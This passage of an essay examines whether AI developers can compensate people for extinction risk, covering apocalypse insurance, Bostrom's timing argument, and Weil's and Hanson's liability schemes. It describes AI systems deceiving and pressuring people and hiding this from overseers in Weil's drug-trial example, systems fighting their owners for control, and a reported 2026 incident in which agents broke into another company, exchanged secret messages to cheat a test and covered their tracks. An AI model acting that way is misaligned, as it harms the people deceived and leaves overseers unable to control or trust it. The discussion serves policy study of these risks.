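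Soares proposes that apocalypse insurance pay out first. Insurance that paid only after extinction would be very cheap, since the insurer would never have to pay a claim. Developers would instead immediately pay every person they put at risk, which makes the scheme closer to a fee than to insurance. A company could lower its premium by becoming safer. Ideally, Soares thinks, the premium would equal the chance that the company destroys the world multiplied by the value of everything humanity could achieve in the future, including beyond Earth.

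He does not claim to have worked out the details. He would let companies pay partly with shares of the value their technology creates, or by borrowing against that value. But he doubts that the future is theirs to give away, since a developer who did the job properly would leave humanity free to decide what to do with it. He also asks whether a company should count all the benefits of its AI. If another group would have delivered the same benefits slightly later and more safely, the company has contributed only the difference. He leaves open whether people who would never be born because of an extinction are owed payment, and who would collect it for them.

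Someone also has to estimate the risk. Soares suggests that large prediction markets, where people bet real money on future events, might help. These would have the same flaw as the market in death payments, because anyone who bet on extinction and won could not collect. Bettors can avoid this by having the optimist pay first. For example, an optimist gives a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist returns $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. But a pessimist might take this bet because he is short of cash, so the odds would be a poor guide to what he believes.

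Soares nevertheless favours a worldwide shutdown of AI development, enforced by states, until people understand what they are doing. He would prefer a scheme that needed no force, in which others refused to trade with a company that had not paid, but he doubts that the world can organize one. States already exist and have managed to cooperate over nuclear weapons. He does not expect government action to work well either, which is partly why he spent years on technical research. He turned to governments after that research failed to produce a solution.

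His two positions are consistent if no developer could afford the premium, because charging it would then have the same effect as banning the work, but they conflict if some developer could pay.

### What a developer could afford

To work out a premium, someone has to put a price on a small risk of death. Economists usually infer one from what people accept in ordinary life. If a worker takes a job with an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year for an extra $10 a year, then 100,000 such workers together receive $1 million for one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. Agencies in the United States use figures above $10 million, and people in poor countries accept much less. Assuming $1 million for everyone, and 8.2 billion people, the premiums would be:

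| Risk of extinction | Payment per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $0.10 | $820 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 | $8.2 billion |
| 1 in 117,000 | $8.54 | $70 billion |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion |
| 1% | $10,000 | $82 trillion |
| 10% | $100,000 | $820 trillion |

A developer with $70 billion a year could therefore pay for only about a 1 in 117,000 risk each year, even if it spent nothing on computers or salaries. A 1% risk would cost well over half of what the world produces in a year. Borrowing would not solve the problem, because money is only a claim on goods and services. If everyone received $10,000 at once and tried to spend it, they would mostly drive up prices, and the payment would buy much less than $10,000 did before.

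The upper rows of the table are a problem for P4, however. Huw Price used a comparison with airliners to suggest that people may ignore an extinction risk only if it is below about 1 in 10 million. A project with a 1 in 1 million risk is ten times over that limit, but its developer would owe $8.2 billion, which a very large company could pay. So P4 is false for some projects that a strict version of P3 would cover. But it is true for risks close to the size that worried researchers describe. Even a project responsible for a fiftieth of a 10% risk would owe $16.4 trillion.

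A developer who sincerely believes its risk is 1 in 1 million could offer to pay the $8.2 billion. The offer would be some evidence of sincerity, but it would not show that the estimate was right. If the true risk were 0.1%, each person would have received $1 for bearing a risk that called for $1,000 in compensation.

Getting a dollar to every person on Earth could also cost more than a dollar per person. Nozick suggests keeping central records and settling only the net amounts every few months. For pollution that does each victim a few cents' worth of damage, he imagines firms of "public's agents" that would charge a yearly fee to collect payments for their clients. Something similar might work for small AI premiums in countries with good banks, but people without a bank account or identity papers would be much harder to reach.

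### Why the price rises with the risk

The $1 million figure comes from tiny risks and does not apply to large ones. Someone who accepts $10 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not accept certain death for $1 million. Money is useful only to people who survive to spend it, and each extra dollar improves a life less than the one before.

Suppose a woman with $200,000 rates her life at 80 out of 100, and no amount of money could bring it to 100. She rates being dead at 0. She will accept a risk of death only if her chance of surviving, multiplied by her rating of life with the money, is at least 80. For a 10% risk, she needs enough money to raise her rating to about 89. For a 20% risk, she would need to reach 100, which is impossible, so she would refuse any amount.

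If her rating is 100 × w ÷ (w + $50,000), where w is her wealth, her price for a risk p works out as:

price = $1 million × p ÷ (1 − 5p)

| Risk of death | Price at a flat $1 million per life | Her price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $10,526 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $66,667 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 15% | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| 19% | $190,000 | $3.8 million |
| 20% or more | $200,000 or more | None |

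The exact figures depend on the formula, but if there is any limit to how much money can improve a life, then above some level of risk no payment is enough. At a 10% risk, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, paying everyone enough to accept it would cost $1.64 quadrillion, about fifteen years of world output.

The rising price also matters when several companies endanger the same people. If one company imposes a 0.5% risk, the woman would ask for $5,128. If ten companies each impose that risk, and the risks add up to 5%, she would ask for $66,667, or $6,667 per company. If each company calculated the price as if it were the only one, together they would underpay her by about $15,000.

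Prices based on the pay for dangerous jobs are probably too low for the risk of extinction, because extinction would also kill the children for whom many people take those jobs. The payment would have to arrive early, since $10,000 is worth very little to someone with only a week left to spend it.

Some people would refuse any price, even for a small risk. They may be sincere even though almost everyone sometimes crosses a busy road to save a few dollars. A person can accept danger from traffic and still refuse to let a company gamble with their children's lives. Others might refuse in order to get a higher price. If a developer needed signatures from all 8.2 billion people on Earth, the last person to sign could demand a billion dollars.

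P1 avoids the problem of tactical refusals because it requires compensation, not consent. A developer could pay each person enough to compensate them for the risk without getting their permission. But someone would have to find out how much each of billions of people would need, and those people would have an incentive to exaggerate.

### AI's benefits as the payment

Developers might reply that people will receive something much better than cash. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a serious subject, makes a detailed case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today could gain from a very dangerous gamble. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient will probably die within months without the operation,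 which could either kill him or give him many more years. Bostrom argues that everyone is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within a few decades.

He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He takes 40 years as the average time people have left, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever:

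(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The gamble raises a person's life expectancy for any risk of death below about 97%. By this measure, a person facing a 1% risk needs no payment, because the gamble adds about 1,346 years to her life expectancy even after subtracting the 0.4 years she loses to the risk.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. Even 33% is far above most researchers' estimates of the risk.

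Bostrom also asks how long to delay launch for safety research. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people will die during that year. Each of them loses an 80% chance of a much longer life, which is also a loss of about 2 points. The two nearly cancel, and the best wait in his model is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year lowers it by 5 points and the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points, so the best wait is over nine years, until the risk is about 19%.

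Bostrom recognizes that people do not value their lives so simply. Few would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. He therefore tries a version in which additional years bring diminishing value, years further in the future count for less, and life after success is twice as good. With the same 20% starting risk and rate of safety progress, the recommended wait grows to 1.1 years, and the risk at launch is still 17.9%.

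In the more elaborate versions of Bostrom's analysis, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. These versions often favour developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and lists ways a badly run pause could do harm. In the working paper on his website, he calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he calls this "plausible" and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

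### Deaths that a delay would not prevent

Simple arithmetic shows why Bostrom's argument deserves an answer. About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day, while a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths. If superintelligence ended ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would save lives on average only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by at least three-quarters of a percentage point.

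Superintelligence probably would not end deaths from ageing that quickly, because doctors would still have to test treatments and get them to people in every country. Bostrom makes this point about AI systems that fall just short of human level. People may also find treatments for ageing without taking the gamble, and he accepts that this would change his answer. If it became clear that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch fifty years from now, when the risk would be very small. Some readers complained that his paper treats medical progress as a side case, when it is the obvious alternative to a gamble whose main attraction is longer life.

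A rights theorist has a more basic objection. Nozick's rights do not oblige anyone to help others, so a developer that holds back does not cross the boundaries of a man dying of cancer, even if he might have lived had it gone ahead, but it would cross his healthy neighbour's boundaries if it went ahead and killed her. The man might reasonably accept a high risk because he could gain so much. His neighbour faces the same risk for a much smaller benefit, and his gain does not compensate her.

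Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives very different launch dates for a woman with 8 years left to live and a child with 70. Assuming, crudely, that each faces a constant yearly chance of death, the best date is today for the woman and fourteen years from now for the child, when the risk would be about 11%. They cannot both have the date that suits them, because any launch exposes both of them to the risk.

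### Who agreed to the operation?

Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, objects in his reply, *Full speed ahead!*, that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent, which Bostrom never mentions. He suspects that most people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not name 95% or even 1%, and would think the question crazy. He also criticizes Bostrom for considering people's well-being while largely ignoring what they want. One could answer that people are confused about their own interests, but Haggstrom calls this a kind of paternalism he does not favour when everyone might die as a result.

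Haggstrom asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population rather than unanimous consent, which he thinks would amount to a complete ban. That is a sensible democratic standard, but it does not satisfy P1, because a majority cannot waive other people's rights. It could reduce the total payment, though. If 60% of people accepted a 1% risk without payment, a developer would have to pay only the other 3.3 billion, or about $33 trillion.

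Online critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised related objections. One wrote that, in its surgery analogy, a utilitarian planner seems to decide when to operate, whatever the patient prefers. Others pointed out that people alive today want their children to live and humanity to continue, and that some outcomes could be worse than death. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view, which he would not endorse as the whole truth, and that voters spend far less on future generations than on themselves. He may well be right about voters, but someone who does little for the year 2500 may still care strongly whether anyone is alive then, and Nozick's test for compensation uses the victim's own preferences.

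By the same test, a cure for ageing is worth only as much as the person receiving it thinks it is. Many people, including many religious people, would not want to live for 1,400 years. The cure may not compensate them at all, and some would find a world of people who live that long worse than the present one.

Children are in the weakest position because they cannot consent to the risk, and about two billion people are under 15. Parents can consent to surgery for a sick child because the child needs it. No responsible surgeon would perform an operation with a 1% death rate on a healthy ten-year-old to prevent a heart attack at eighty, particularly if a safer operation might be available in ten years. A developer could pay $10,000 into a trust fund for every child, but children who died before growing up would never benefit from it.

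### Dividing the gains

Even if everyone expected AI to make them better off by their own preferences, so that full compensation looked easy, an objection similar to Nozick's would apply. He objected that full compensation gives the whole gain from a trade to the person who crosses the boundary. A patient who would accept a 97% risk of death as a last resort is still entitled to ask for a safer method, a different surgeon or a lower fee. If people could negotiate with developers beforehand, they would probably insist on more safety work as well as a share of the profits.

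Developers also have reasons to accept more risk than other people would. Binder's earlier model, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), suggested that an extinction risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival would accept a higher risk. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but does not pursue the point in his paper. If such people decide when to launch, they expose everyone else to a level of risk chosen to suit their own interests.

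Several proposals would spread the profits more widely. Under a windfall clause, an idea developed at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. If it promised half of any annual profit above 1% of world output (about $1.1 trillion), a company that made $5.1 trillion in a year would give away $2 trillion, or $244 per person. At that rate, it would take 41 years to compensate people for a single 1% risk. The clause would still be worth having, because it would direct money to people who could otherwise gain little from AI. But the company pays only if the gamble succeeds, so people would receive nothing if it failed and everyone died.

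For the same reason, an expected benefit does not count as a payment. Suppose a man takes $1,000 from your savings without asking and bets it for you on a game that doubles the money 60% of the time. Your expected gain is $200. If he loses, he cannot say that he already compensated you with the chance of winning. You might have agreed to the bet if he had asked, and then you would have no complaint.

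People can turn a chance of future profit into a payment now if they own it and can sell it. Developers could give everyone shares, and anyone who disliked the gamble could sell theirs and spend the money before the outcome was known. This works where selling death payments fails, because shares in a successful AI company pay out only if people are alive to collect. The total payment would equal what buyers thought the company was worth. If a company worth $1 trillion gave away every share, each person would receive about $122. At $1 million per life, that would compensate them for an extinction risk of 1 in 8,200.

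## What liability can do before and after a disaster

A developer that imposed a serious risk of extinction could not afford to compensate everyone in advance, and nobody could collect from it afterwards. But liability can also prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take more care, and to drop a project if it expects the damages to exceed the earnings. If this worked for AI, governments might not need a ban, because developers would stop on their own wherever the danger outweighed the gains.

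Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked out this idea in detail. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a 1 in 1 million chance of destroying the world. The gamble has an expected value of $50 billion to the company. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, its expected cost to everyone else is $82 billion, so a company that had to bear that cost would turn it down. If courts valued a life at $1 million, the cost would be only $8.2 billion and the company would go ahead.

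### Careful drivers and pet tigers

Under **negligence**, people owe damages only if they failed to take reasonable care. When a driver runs someone over, the court asks whether she was speeding, drunk or texting. As Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the court does not ask whether she needed such a large car or whether her trip was worth the danger to other people.

Under **strict liability**, people owe damages even if they were careful. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes as unusual activities that carry a high risk even when people take reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. The owner of a pet tiger is also strictly liable if it injures a neighbour, even if the cage was well built.

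Suppose an AI company runs every standard safety test, and a 1 in 1,000 chance remains that criminals will use its system to do $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million. Under negligence, the company will probably owe nothing if the damage happens, so it can ignore that $1 million when it decides whether to release the system, whereas under strict liability it has to take the $1 million into account.

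Weil prefers strict liability for AI because nobody yet knows which precautions would make the most capable systems safe. A victim who sues for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts are unlikely to accept "not building the system" as one. He told Filan that the law on defective products has a similar weakness, because the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he adds that negligence rewards companies only for adopting established safety practices, while strict liability also rewards them for inventing better ones.

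### Harms larger than the company

Lawyers call someone **judgment-proof** if they cannot pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this changes behaviour. A person with $30,000 loses no more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. Shavell also imagined an electricity company with $100 million in assets. It might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it could lose only the $100 million.

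An AI company could be much richer and still have this problem. Suppose it owns $1 trillion and runs a project with a 0.1% chance of disaster:

| Size of the disaster | Expected harm | Company's expected bill |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Extinction, at $1 million per life | $8.2 trillion | $0 |

The damages a company pays rise with the harm it causes only until they equal its assets. Beyond that, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra, and if no courts survive, it pays nothing. The company's managers would also die in an extinction, which gives them some reason to be careful, but their own lives are a tiny part of what everyone would lose.

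In Shavell's model, a person spends an amount x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If the accident would do harm L, the best amount of care for society is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × L

A person whose assets y are less than L will instead choose the level of care that minimizes x + p(x) × y, because y is the most they can lose. They therefore take too little care, and if y is small enough they take none.

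Shavell also found that this problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a safety measure costs $800 million and would halve the 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. It prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so the company ought to buy it. Under strict liability, the measure cuts the company's expected bill from $1 billion to $500 million. That saving is less than the measure's cost, so the company doesn't buy it. Under negligence, a company that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens. If courts would consider this measure reasonable, buying it removes the whole $1 billion expected bill, so the company buys it.

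This is awkward for Weil because his preferred rule can produce less care than negligence, the rule he wants to replace. Negligence loses this advantage, though, if no court could determine which measures were reasonable, which is his main objection to applying it to AI. It also loses the advantage when measures are expensive. If this one cost $2 billion, the company would skip it under either rule.

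Shavell considers several remedies. Governments can require dangerous businesses to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. They can also make shareholders or parent companies pay, set safety rules, or send people to prison. He thinks each remedy has faults and a combination is probably best. Requiring large assets, for example, would exclude a small chemical firm that could easily pay its expected losses of $100,000 a year but not the few million dollars its worst accident might cost.

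Most of these remedies require courts and officials that still exist after the disaster. Ten trillion-dollar companies could in principle jointly pay for a $10 trillion disaster, though they would have to sell all their assets in a ruined economy. Even that would be impossible after human extinction. Officials can, however, enforce safety rules before a disaster.

When someone is killed, courts in almost every American state award damages only for relatives' losses and any suffering before death, not for the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil explained to Filan that damages for a quick and painless human extinction would therefore be zero, even if a court still existed to award them, because no relatives would survive. He doubts that judges would apply the rule so literally, but he still wants states to change it, since most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would probably be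 deaths.

### Charging for disasters that did not happen

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a three-part plan to collect damages for catastrophes before they happen. Weil was still presenting the plan in February 2026, according to a talk announcement (Harvard College, 2026).

Weil proposes that courts or legislatures treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, and the required coverage would rise with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the company could deploy it only if an insurer agreed to cover that harm or the company had enough money to cover it. Weil hopes this would restrain companies whose managers do not believe in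 the danger, because insurers' profits depend on caution.

Weil's most original proposal is to award punitive damages, which courts add to compensation, after a **near miss**. A near miss is a limited harm that a company can pay for, caused by conduct that could have led to a catastrophe.

Weil imagines an AI system assigned to recruit patients for the trial of a risky drug. When honest recruitment fails, the system deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the staff. The drug injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. Ordinary damages would cover only that $10 million. But the company did not know that its system would fail in such a limited way. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do much more damage. Suppose the jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe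 costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so Weil would give each patient another $20 million.

The award is meant to work as a price, since a company may go ahead if it expects to earn more than it will have to pay. But in Nozick's terms, a penalty on top of full compensation amounts to prohibition. The award would also give the patients 200 times what they lost and give nothing to everyone else the system might have killed. Even if the court divided the $2 billion among all 8.2 billion people, each would get 24 cents, and only after a near miss. So the proposal could make dangerous conduct rarer, but it would not satisfy P1, which requires payment to the victims or to everyone at risk.

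### How large the award must be

A company expects to pay the full cost of its risk only if the award accounts for the chance that there is no judgment. Suppose its conduct creates $5 billion of expected uninsurable harm, for example a 0.05% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and there is a 20% chance of a near miss that leads to a judgment. If the court awards $5 billion, the company expects to pay only $1 billion. The award has to be $25 billion for the company to expect to pay $5 billion.

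In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages (S) that each plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total harm that the company should have expected to cause and could have paid for. EP measures how much the precautions that would have prevented this injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of EP over all the injuries.

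In the $5 billion case, suppose the near miss does $100 million of damage to a single victim. A 20% chance of that damage is an expected harm of $20 million, so CP ÷ CT is 5. Because there is only one kind of injury, EP and EA are equal. The formula gives $5 billion × 5, or $25 billion, which is the right answer.

But Weil also suggests estimating CT by working out how much harm the system actually did. CT is then $100 million, CP ÷ CT is 1, and the award is only $5 billion, a fifth of what it should be. His drug trial example follows this second reading, since the patients share exactly $2 billion. That would be correct only if a near miss and a successful lawsuit had been certain. If the chance of both had been 10%, the patients should have shared $20 billion, or $200 million each. A court that adopted the formula should therefore use the harm expected beforehand for CT.

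The last part of the formula awards more money for injuries that reveal more danger. Suppose a system harms two people equally, one by giving bad medical advice and the other by deceiving its supervisors. Halving the risk of bad advice would cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, so EP for that injury is 0.2. Halving the risk of deception would also halve the uninsurable risk, so EP for that injury is 1. The average is 0.6. If punitive damages total $6 billion, the first victim gets $1 billion and the second gets $5 billion. The company therefore saves much more by preventing deception than by improving its medical advice.

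No formula for damages helps if the company cannot pay the award. With $1 trillion in assets and a 20% chance of a judgment, the most a company can expect to pay is $200 billion. At $1 million per life, that equals the expected harm from a 1 in 41,000 risk of extinction. A company that imposes a larger risk can expect to pay less than the full cost of that risk, although a one-in-five chance of losing everything would deter many companies.

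Weil describes this limit in terms of "warning shots", or near misses. If there are 1,000 warning shots for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable harm. If there are only ten, awards will probably not deter the worst risks. He told Filan that insurance policies now cover at most about $10 billion. With 1,000 warning shots, awards of that size could account for a $10 trillion catastrophe. Accounting for extinction, valued at $8.2 quadrillion, would take 820,000 warning shots.

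### Hanson's checklist

Before Weil, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler scheme in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself extremely quickly and then escaping control. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real and cost little if it was not.

He reasoned that for the disaster to happen, the system must improve itself in secret, change its values, hide this from its owners and then defeat them. For every case in which it does all of this, there should be many in which it tries to hide its plans and fails, or escapes but is too limited to do much damage. If companies had to pay more the closer they came to the disaster, they would work harder to avoid the disaster itself.

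Hanson would make liability strict, require insurance, and set the damages (D) by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^n

H is the harm done, and lawmakers would choose M and F. The exponent n is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. Seven concern what the system was doing: improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceiving people, greatly changing its values, fighting its owners for control, or stealing other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

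Suppose M is $1 million, F is 3 and the harm is $10 million. The damages are $99 million if two conditions are met, about $2.7 billion if five are met, and about $72 billion if all eight are met. Hanson would give most of this money to a wide group of people, so that victims received little more than they lost. According to Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said he could imagine the scheme helping if it applied worldwide.

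A great advantage of Hanson's formula is that a jury never has to estimate the probability of extinction. Weil told Filan that the formula still leaves more to judgment than it appears to, because a system can be partly self-improving or somewhat deceptive. He also sees no reason to weight all eight conditions equally. Weil's own formula tracks expected harm directly, but he admits that nobody can yet estimate its terms well. A legislature might do best to use Hanson's method, with conditions and weights based on research into which failures are most closely linked to catastrophe.

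### What judges and juries could do

American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil wants them to award them even when a developer has been careful. Courts also limit how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, because the US Constitution forbids taking property without due process of law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards would be acceptable if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation was ten to one or more, and the ratio in the drug trial is 200 to one.

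Weil replies that punitive damages are mainly meant to deter people when compensation alone would deter them too little, which has nothing to do with malice. State courts could change their own rule. He thinks a statute announcing the awards in advance might also satisfy the Supreme Court, which is partly concerned that defendants have fair notice. But he told Filan not to expect judges to act. Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky made a similar argument decades ago, and the courts did not follow it. Legislators rarely expand liability either, and some of those Weil has talked to are afraid of the technology lobby. He is more hopeful about times when politicians are already considering a ban, because making companies pay would then look like the moderate choice.

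Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate the risk even if they had the power. He expects their figures to be improvised, to vary widely, and to omit much of what experts know. This would give companies such a confusing signal that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He would rather have developers pay the government a fee, based on surveys of experts, before each training run.

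Weil wants specialists to help juries by studying particular routes to disaster. Suppose testers estimate a 5% chance that a system could shut down a national power grid, and a 2% chance that it would if it could. The chance of a shutdown is then 0.1%, so if the damage would be $1 trillion, this route adds $1 billion to N. The total across routes is a minimum, because testers can't assess routes that nobody has thought of. The jury has to estimate what a reasonable developer would have believed at the time, so it shouldn't raise the figure simply because something went wrong.

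Weil rightly says that every policy on AI risk, including regulation, depends on some estimate of the danger. A jury can at least see how a system failed, while a regulator must decide before anything has happened. Weil also told Filan that juries need only be roughly right on average. This is less convincing when a company might go bankrupt, because erratic juries make the judgment-proof problem worse. Suppose the correct award is $25 billion, and half of all juries award $5 billion while half award $45 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $30 billion can pay only that much of the larger award, so its average payment is $17.5 billion.

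### Systems that give no warning

Weil's scheme gives companies a reason to prevent near misses, but doing so may not prevent catastrophes. A company could train a system not to tell the small lies that lead to lawsuits, without fixing whatever would make it dangerous once it became more powerful. In the $5 billion case, suppose the company cuts the chance of a near miss from 20% to 2% without making a catastrophe less likely. The correct award rises to $250 billion, but if the company has only $100 billion, its expected bill falls from $5 billion to $2 billion. It also loses most of the warnings it might have learned from.

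Weil concedes this problem and partly addresses it with the elasticity terms in his formula, which assign the largest awards to injuries whose prevention would also reduce the uninsurable risk. But this works only if courts can identify those injuries, and a developer that wanted to prevent injuries without reducing that risk would know better than anyone else how to do so. A company could also keep a near miss secret. Rewards for employees who report one would help, although Weil does not include them in his plan.

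The most serious difficulty is a catastrophe that comes without any near miss. Filan suggests that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between to sue over. Weil gives several reasons to expect something in between. A system might care only about finishing its present task and not mind being caught afterwards. Another might try to take control too early and fail, because it expects its developers to retrain it soon and can't wait. He adds that companies will take care as long as they think a near miss is likely, even if none happens.

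These replies are reasonable for moderately capable systems but weakest for the systems that worry people most. A system able to take permanent control may also recognize that an early failure would ruin its chances. Weil accepts that if developers and insurers were confident that near misses were rare, his plan would deter too little and other policies would be necessary.

Liability also works badly when no single company causes the harm. In Weil's example, a company publishes a powerful model, its rivals learn from it and catch up, the leading companies hurry, and one of them releases a dangerous system. Nobody could successfully sue the company that published the model. Liability would work even less well against the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because most of the decisions behind it would be lawful and would injure nobody in a way that a court could recognize.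 Governments can also usually refuse to let people sue them, and Weil doubts that the threat of damages would change the behaviour of a state that had taken over its AI companies.

### Does strict liability help the people it protects?

Many legal scholars favour strict liability for AI because victims will rarely be able to prove what went wrong inside a system. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that these scholars have left out the cost of insurance. Mark Geistfeld, a professor at New York University, is the lead drafter of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and the institute's work influences judges.

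Geistfeld's argument starts from the fact that many victims already have their own insurance. Suppose an AI product injures a customer, and her health insurance covers the $20,000 hospital bill. Under strict liability, the company also buys insurance against that bill and adds the cost to its prices, so she pays for the same protection twice. If strict liability prevents $5 worth of injuries per customer each year but raises the yearly price by $15, customers are $10 worse off. Geistfeld says that strict liability could harm the people it is supposed to protect if the gain in safety is smaller than the extra insurance cost.

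This is a good reason for caution about making AI companies strictly liable for every ordinary accident. It is a much weaker reason in the case of catastrophes, because nobody has insurance that would pay out after an extinction, so liability would have nothing to duplicate. Many of the people at risk would also never buy the product. Lawmakers could limit strict liability to near misses and leave ordinary accidents under negligence. Courts would then have to decide in each case whether an accident was a near miss, and companies would spend heavily to argue that theirs was not.

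### What the law allows now

Under existing American law, as Weil describes it, victims' clearest claim is negligence. The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities could cover AI without a new statute, but he thinks courts are unlikely to apply it to software unless they come to take AI risk more seriously. Victims must also show that the harm was foreseeable. A driver who cuts you off is not liable if someone else hits you two miles down the road, even though you would not have been there without the delay. AI companies often say that their systems might cause harm, but exactly how a system goes wrong will almost always be a surprise. Whether a victim wins may depend on how broadly the judge describes the danger.

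California came close to adopting a stricter law in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Anthropic asked the state to concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" and to drop much of the enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred. Weil pointed out that holding companies responsible afterward cannot work for human extinction, a danger Anthropic's chief executive had acknowledged by signing the Center for AI Safety's statement on it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans but caps fines at $1 million per violation.

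The European Union has gone further on ordinary harm. Its Product Liability Directive of 2024 extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims still have to show a defect, although courts can presume one in technically complex cases. The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Victims of ordinary accidents may therefore find it easier to get compensation in Europe than in America, but neither system makes a developer pay for risking a catastrophe that did not happen.

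AI companies and their victims are also often in different countries. Tran argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected compensation and liability, particularly for harms that cross borders. Weil would like countries, especially the United States and China, to sign treaties to enforce each other's court judgments, but he is not sure this is feasible.

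### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian news article based partly on reporting by Politico, says several hundred agents took part. They exchanged over 70,000 secret messages while looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and they tried to hide their tracks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most serious incident the company had identified.

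This looks very much like the near misses that Weil and Hanson had in mind. The agents went beyond the limits that their developers had set and did damage that OpenAI could pay for. At least three of the conditions on Hanson's list seem to apply, because the agents acted by themselves, deceived people, and used another company's computers without permission, which is close to stealing. OpenAI could reply that the agents' only goal was to pass a test. Weil accepts that a developer may have risked little if it could show it was confident that its system had such narrow goals. That would be hard to show here, because OpenAI evidently did not expect the agents to break into another company.

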